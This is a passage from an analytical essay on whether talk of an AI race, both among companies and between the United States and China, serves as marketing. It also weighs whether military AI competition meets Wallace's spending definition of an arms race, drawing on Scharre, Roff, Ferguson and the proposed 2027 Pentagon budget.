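It is hard to tell how much the lobbying mattered. Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI in January, two months before OpenAI sent its proposals, so he needed little persuading about regulation. The companies welcomed the plan. The day after its launch, the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collected praise from technology executives, and in October OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was "pleased" with it and wanted more help with energy. The industry also had allies in the government. Krishnan came from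 Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another senior adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI.

In *The Big AI State*, a brief for the research institute Data & Society, Chen (2026) argues that the government has gone beyond deregulation and is actively organising the AI market. The government lets data centre projects skip environmental reviews and build on federal land, promotes American AI abroad, and buys stakes in important suppliers. These measures are the subsidy one would expect if race talk serves as marketing.

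Chen gives market pressure as a cause alongside competition with China. He cites an estimate that the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 per cent in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centres and information technology. A government in that position has a strong reason to keep the boom going, regardless of competition with China.

Yau, Haugen and colleagues go further in *AI First* (2026), written for the progressive Climate and Community Institute. They call the urgency of the race "an industry-led hype cycle" that replaces democratic control with the wishes of investors. They calculate that Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet avoided $50 billion in federal taxes in 2025, leaving them with more cash to build data centres. But they attribute this largely to low taxes on companies in general, so the figure is poor evidence that talk of an AI race benefits these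 companies financially.

Their figures also show that local opposition helped to block or stall 48 data centre projects, worth $156 billion, in 2025. Many of the people living near the sites were evidently not persuaded by race talk that the country needed to win.

### Whether alarm sells

There is much less evidence that the call to slow down has raised investment or adoption. Bender and Hanna cite large sums, including the $10 billion that Microsoft said it would invest in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the pause letter. They also cite the $27.1 billion that venture capitalists put into AI in the second quarter of 2024, nearly half of everything they invested. Investors were excited about AI, but it isn't possible to tell from that figure how much was due to frightening predictions, hopeful ones, or the ordinary expectation of profit.

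The AI Now Institute asserts that warnings have backfired, "fueling adoption and bolstering industry players", but gives no figures or source for this. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with news headlines, reading about existential risk made participants see AI as more capable of destroying humanity. Someone can believe this without wanting to buy an AI product, and the experiments did not measure whether participants became keener to use AI or invest in it.

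Surveys suggest that alarm about AI, even if it works as marketing, has not made AI popular with the public. In a March 2026 NBC News poll cited by Yau and colleagues, 46 per cent of American voters viewed AI negatively and 26 per cent viewed it positively. More than half thought its risks outweighed its benefits.

Businesses may be easier to frighten into buying AI, though the fear is of falling behind competitors. Chen cites a McKinsey report in which nearly eight in ten companies said they used generative AI and about as many said it had made no difference to their profits. Hanna says in the KQED interview that managers adopt it because they expect competitors to "leave you in the dust" otherwise. This kind of race talk is aimed at customers and could work on a manager who has never worried about extinction. It supports the view that race talk sells AI, but it is no reason to blame the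 pause letter.

The best examples of people profiting from alarm involve calls to win the AI race. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay warning that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI, and called for a trillion-dollar construction programme. He soon started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund is worth more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer.

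### What a motive can prove

Even if alarm did sell AI, it could still be justified, just as worry about floods can be justified even though it benefits flood insurers. The AI Now Institute had other reasons to doubt the companies' promises, including a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Those reasons bear on whether the promises are true, while the companies' financial interest is only a reason to check them carefully. Some self-interested claims about rapid progress have since held up well, as the mathematical proofs of 2026 show.

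In the summer of 2023, the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly answered *Nature*'s editors in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). They begin by asking whether AI poses existential risks to humanity, and count the editors among critics who want to push that question aside. The *Nature* editorial's passage about investment and regulation does leave the question unanswered, because the industry could benefit from a warning even if it is entirely correct.

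The fact that someone benefits from a warning also doesn't show why they gave it. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) instead tries to infer motives from conduct. It discusses a May 2023 statement in which AI executives and researchers called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It argues that if the executives thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres at once. This is a fair challenge, but an executive may sincerely believe in the danger and also believe, perhaps mistakenly or through self-deception, that closing his company would only give the lead to a less careful one.

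The pause letter is especially hard to explain as marketing, because the institute was asking companies to stop making their next product, and nobody from OpenAI signed. A cynic could answer that the pause covered only new training, so OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 while its rivals paused. Supporting a pause also requires little sacrifice if nobody expects it to happen. These points may explain why a company would welcome such a letter, but not why a nonprofit and many academics would write and sign one.

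Companies' motives are easier to test when lawmakers propose a binding rule. Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", and fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against what the AI Now Institute calls a minor safety provision. Anthropic, which presents itself as the more cautious company, first opposed SB 1047 and then said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". A company can support regulation and still dislike a particular bill, but anyone who took the companies' alarm in 2023 as a promise to accept rules had reason to feel misled.

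The critics have a reply that does not depend on motives. The AI Now Institute writes that existential risk arguments "coincidentally" have the same effect as the industry's sales pitch, which allows that the people making them may be sincere. Transformer likewise grants that some who warn about China are true believers, and asks what effect their story has. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its plan, gives one example. She reports that a Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is a single anecdote, but it describes the kind of harm in Grace's second game, where each side has a reason to rush if it believes the other will.

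This is the stronger form of the critics' argument, but it still depends on whether the warnings are true. If AI does threaten a catastrophe, people might reasonably accept some unwanted investment in exchange for hearing about it in time. Bender and Hanna think the threat is imaginary, so for them any such investment is too much. Someone who thinks the danger is real could accept everything they say about the industry's profits and still want the warning.

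The call to win the race has to meet the same test. If China is racing for decisive power through AI, the companies that profit from warning about it may also be right to do so. Transformer doubts that premise, noting that China's main AI strategy, AI+, does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading useful applications through the economy. However, China's latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths" for general AI, wording vague enough that either side could cite it.

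## The case against calling AI competition between states an arms race

Well before the pause letter, security scholars were arguing over whether China is racing for decisive power through AI. In their field, an arms race is an abnormally fast military build-up by rival states in response to each other. Several of these scholars accept that countries are competing over AI but deny that the competition fits this definition. They also worry that calling it an arms race could do harm.

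### Many technologies, mostly civilian

Heather Roff, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, made this case in "The frame problem", a 2019 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. She argues that AI is many technologies, each usually one part of a larger system, which she writes as "AI +". A drone that recognises vehicles, for instance, also needs an airframe, a camera, a radio link and people who know how to use it. A country can be ahead in one kind of AI and behind in another, and a lead may be of little use if the rest of the system is poor.

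Roff also pointed out that countries are competing in research, business and everyday use of AI as well as in war. Mecklin's introduction to the same issue, *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, quotes her conclusion that this "is not really an arms race". She warned that treating it as one could lead to policies that "escalate rivalry between states" and make actual conflict more likely. For example, a government that sees a rival's medical research as part of an arms race has a reason to cut off joint work, which the rival may take as a hostile act.

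Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, asked what countries were supposed to be racing towards. Machine learning has uses ranging from recognising objects in images to composing symphonies, so it is hard to say what it would mean for a nation to win. They thought talk of a race would also discourage the United States and China from sharing data and software to deal with pandemics or natural disasters. But they wanted the United States to stay ahead in military AI.

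In the same issue as Roff, the cyberspace scholar Chris Demchak agreed that AI did not signal a new arms race, but she still worried that a technologically dominant China would threaten free expression and democratic self-government around the world.

States could be in an arms race over AI even though it has many civilian uses. Steel and shipyards also had many peaceful uses when Britain and Germany were racing to build battleships before the First World War. That was an arms race because of what the two countries were spending on their navies, so deciding whether AI competition is one requires looking at military budgets.

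### Wallace's spending test

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) uses a definition that Michael Wallace proposed in 1979 to argue that AI competition between states is not an arms race. Scharre served as a US Army Ranger and later, at the Pentagon, headed the group that drafted the first American military policy on autonomous weapons. He now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

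Wallace defines an arms race as abnormally fast, simultaneous growth in the military spending of at least two countries, caused by their military rivalry rather than by unrelated domestic factors. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25.

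The United States and China are arguably the kind of rivals an arms race requires, but in 2021 Scharre found that spending on military AI was far too small to count as one. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of a budget of more than $700 billion.

The Pentagon's spending on AI research is small compared with the budget growth that Wallace counts as an arms race. A $700 billion budget that grows by a normal 5 per cent rises by $35 billion in a year. To reach Wallace's threshold of 10 per cent, it would have to rise by another $35 billion, which is seven times the Pentagon's entire spending on AI research. Even if all of that spending had been new in 2020, it would have added only 0.7 of a percentage point to the budget's growth.

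The same sum shows a weakness in the test. The Pentagon could have doubled its spending on AI research in one year and added less than one percentage point to the growth of its whole budget. Wallace's definition is designed to detect rivalries that consume national wealth, so it can miss a race in something cheap. Under the definition, two countries that ruin themselves by building up their forces are still in an arms race, so it doesn't address Grace's doubt that racing benefits the countries that do it.

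Scharre still held this view in October 2025, when he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that military AI is "clearly not an arms race" in the academic sense. He now put AI at about 1 per cent of the defence budget and called it "not even a priority", despite what senior officials said.

He preferred to call it an "adoption competition", a contest over who can put AI to good use. American and Chinese laboratories might be six to twelve months apart, he said, while the US military was at least five and perhaps ten years behind the best available AI. If so, a laboratory's one-year lead gives almost no advantage to an army that cannot use it. This is close to Roff's "AI +", since it places the advantage in the organisation around the software.

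### What the 2027 budget changes

Six months after that interview, the Trump administration asked Congress for much more. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, has three budget lines for AI. By far the largest is $46 billion for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, mostly computing centres that the government would own. According to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*, that programme had received no money in the previous two years.

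Janes reported that the Pentagon's comptroller called the whole request a 42 per cent increase. That implies a budget of about $1,020 billion the year before, so the same calculation can be repeated for that year.

| | Fiscal 2020 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Whole budget | over $700 billion | $1,450 billion |
| Spending on AI | about $5 billion | $48.9 billion |
| AI's share | 0.7% | 3.4% |
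| Extra cost of 10% growth instead of 5% | $35 billion | about $51 billion |

In 2020, AI spending would have covered one-seventh of the difference between normal growth and an arms race. Under the new request, it would cover nearly all of that difference. The comparison is rough because the older figure is an outside estimate of research spread across the budget, while the newer one is the sum of three named budget lines. MeriTalk also describes the $46 billion as funding for a multi-year effort. Still, Scharre's argument that AI spending was too small to matter would no longer hold if Congress approved the request. The administration also wants $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them, and part of that money would pay for software that lets autonomous machines work together.

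The total increase of 42 per cent is well above Wallace's highest figure, but not all of it comes from rivalry with China. The Department of War wants $36 billion for barracks, other facilities and schooling, and $113 billion to revive American defence industries. Some of the $47 billion for munitions would replace missile interceptors that American forces had fired. The AI request fits Wallace's definition better, since its stated purpose is "enduring strategic advantage" and staying ahead of adversaries.

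Congress seems unlikely to approve most of this. All the AI and drone money in these lines is in a $350 billion portion that the administration hoped to pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. In November Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said Congress was out of time for reconciliation and expected a final total closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

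The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the request into the regular budget. Its list of priorities includes munitions, drones and missile defence, but not AI infrastructure. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls the result the largest regular defence budget in American history, adjusted for inflation, at 3.22 per cent of GDP. But the previous year's total included a lot of one-off money, so a final figure near $1 trillion would mean little or no growth overall.

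At the level of spending Congress is likely to approve, Wallace's definition still supports Scharre's conclusion that AI competition is not an arms race. The growth in the administration's request would have met the definition's requirement for the United States, but Wallace also requires a rival's spending to be growing abnormally fast at the same time. An American budget cannot show whether that is happening, and AI spending is hard to measure anywhere. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that even the Pentagon did not have a good figure for its own AI spending.

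### What Scharre fears instead

Scharre thinks military competition over AI is dangerous even though it is not an arms race. He calls it a security dilemma, a situation in which one state makes others less safe by trying to protect itself. The political scientist Charles Glaser has pointed out that making a rival less safe is not always a mistake, because it may deter an attack. But if the rival responds, both can end up worse off. In the First World War, Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Both sides then suffered from a weapon that gave neither much of an advantage.

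If one army lets AI make decisions because it is faster than people, its opponents may have to do the same, even if the AI decides badly. In 2016, Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, asked how America should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators". Battles could eventually move too fast for commanders to limit or stop.

Scharre compares this to the stock market, where automated trading has contributed to "flash crashes", sudden collapses in price. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. Nobody can impose a halt on two countries at war. Rodriguez's summary of the interview uses Scharre's term for the result, "flash wars". Scharre is willing to call this an "arms race in speed", borrowing the looser sense that biologists use for predators and prey. Such a race need not cost much, so Wallace's test would miss it.

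The other danger is a race to the bottom on testing. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft whose rotors tilt so it can take off like a helicopter and fly like a plane. Its developers planned 103 tests of vortex ring state, a condition in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. Under pressure to keep to the schedule, they carried out 33. In April 2000 a V-22 crashed after entering that condition, killing 19 service members, and four crashes during development killed 30 in all. The programme's manager later said that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than doing all the testing they could have done.

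The Osprey's tests were cut to meet a deadline set by a budget, when no rival country was about to build its own. The case therefore shows that armed forces cut tests under time pressure, but not that foreign competition causes them to. If anything, this makes the worry about AI more serious, because fear of China would add to the ordinary pressures. Slow procurement does not guarantee careful testing either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from conception to its first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

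All this supports part of the pause letter, in which the Future of Life Institute also warned that competition could lead people to release systems before anyone could be sure of controlling them. But Scharre's remedies are more modest than a pause. He wants armed forces to test AI properly, let other countries see that they do, and agree on rules where they can. He also advises governments to stop talking about an "AI arms race", because a country that believes in one has a reason to take shortcuts. He does not want the United States to stop adopting military AI.

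### Races against rivals who were not running

Some historical evidence suggests that a mistaken belief in a race can do harm. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, Belfield and Ruhl (2022) describe two occasions when American experts hurried to catch up with a rival who was not ahead.

In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union had a dangerous lead in intercontinental missiles. An American intelligence estimate in 1961 found that the Soviet Union had four, against about forty American ones. The US Army and Navy had doubted the "missile gap", but their objections were sidelined. By hurrying, the United States hastened the arrival of missiles so fast that a president would have only minutes to decide how to respond to warning of an attack.

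The scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. In fact, Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after his advisers told him that a bomb would take three or four years. Belfield and Ruhl still think the scientists were right to go ahead, given how little they knew. They conclude that governments need better intelligence about their rivals before starting a crash programme, but accept that some such programmes are justified.

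Belfield and Ruhl picked two cases in which the fears turned out to be wrong, so these cannot show how often such fears are wrong. But there is reason to expect similar mistakes about AI, because software is hard to inspect, unlike missiles, which an observer can count from a satellite. They cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warned that a country could fairly easily fake an advance in AI and lead others to spend heavily on matching it.

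If race talk can do this kind of damage, how common it is matters. For *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues at CSET, one of the think tanks behind the Biden administration's chip controls, searched more than seven million articles that American news sources published between 2012 and 2020. They checked the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI for four ways of presenting it.

| How the articles presented AI | Uses, 2012–2020 |
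|---|---|
| A competition | 1,702 |
| A threat to jobs | 688 |
| An economic gold rush | 670 |
| Killer robots | 480 |

Competition was easily the most common of the four frames, but it appeared in only 1.3 per cent of the articles about AI in 2020. Most coverage used none of them. As a share of AI articles, the competition frame had peaked in 2015. The researchers still worried that general news outlets were converging on it, and that this could make countries less willing to cooperate on testing and safety.

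These figures are limited evidence of talk about an arms race between states. Imbrie and colleagues counted an article if "AI" or "artificial intelligence" appeared close to a term such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "strategic advantage", and they included competition between companies. Their largest source was PR Newswire, which distributes press releases and accounted for 380 of the 1,702 uses. Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it accounted for 509, or 30 per cent. A good deal of the competitive language therefore came from organisations promoting themselves, and a press release offering customers a "strategic advantage" need not have anything to do with China. The study also ends two years before ChatGPT, so it cannot show how common such language has become since.

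### The view that there are two races

Some writers do speak of an arms race. In a 2023 editorial, Nature's editors complained about talk of AI doom but also wrote that a race to build AI-powered military technology was already under way. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* names arms racing as one of three ways AI makes nuclear war more likely, even though governments are unlikely to let machines launch the weapons.

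The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes "two barely controlled AI races" in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford. One is among a handful of companies, and the other is between the United States and China. He compares the companies to the Mafia families of the 1950s and the two countries to the nuclear powers of the same period.

Ferguson mainly worries that America's lead will frighten China into acting. He points to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding flaws in software, which he expected China to lack for at least six months. He argues that President Xi might reasonably fear a crippling cyberattack and try to preempt it by taking control of the waters around Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Ferguson therefore wants the two governments to negotiate an arms control agreement for AI.

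Ferguson does not test his claims against a definition of an arms race, and his account of what Xi may be thinking is speculation. But he describes a security dilemma, in which one country's gain in security alarms the other into responding. He and Scharre disagree more about the label than about the danger, though they also differ on how much a short lead matters. Ferguson thinks a six-month lead could be enough to start a crisis, while Scharre doubts that armed forces can absorb new AI quickly enough for even a year's lead to matter.

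Some of Ferguson's evidence makes that doubt look weaker than it did in 2025. He quotes a *Financial Times* report that the American military used Claude, alongside software from Palantir, to analyse data during the 2026 war with Iran. Ferguson thinks such reports almost certainly exaggerate AI's contribution but frighten America's adversaries anyway. Even so, armed forces may find it easier to adopt an existing chatbot than to design an aircraft around a new technology. If so, a laboratory's lead would matter sooner in some kinds of military work than in others.

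### Companies and states

Roff and Scharre wrote before the pause letter, which was about companies. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons warned of a "global AI arms race", but its 2023 pause letter described only a race between laboratories. Wallace's definition cannot be used to determine whether such a race exists, because companies have no military budgets. Scharre excluded private investment, the spending that worried the institute, from his total, reasoning that most of it does not go into weapons. Ferguson cites projections that a few large American firms will spend between $4 trillion and $9 trillion on AI over five years.

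Scharre's concern about testing does apply to companies. He suggests that rushing to beat competitors to market may have contributed to accidents involving self-driving cars and airline autopilots. On this point, his article supports the institute's position more than its critics', although the four scholars could reply that the remedy is to hold the manufacturers liable.

The two kinds of race are also hard to separate when an army uses a commercial model. Ferguson thinks that calming the rivalry between the United States and China would reduce the need for such ruthless competition among American companies. It would certainly make them cite China less when they lobby against regulation. But even with a treaty with China, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete for customers and investors. Ferguson therefore proposes a separate, binding agreement among the companies to stop releasing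 ever more advanced models to the public.
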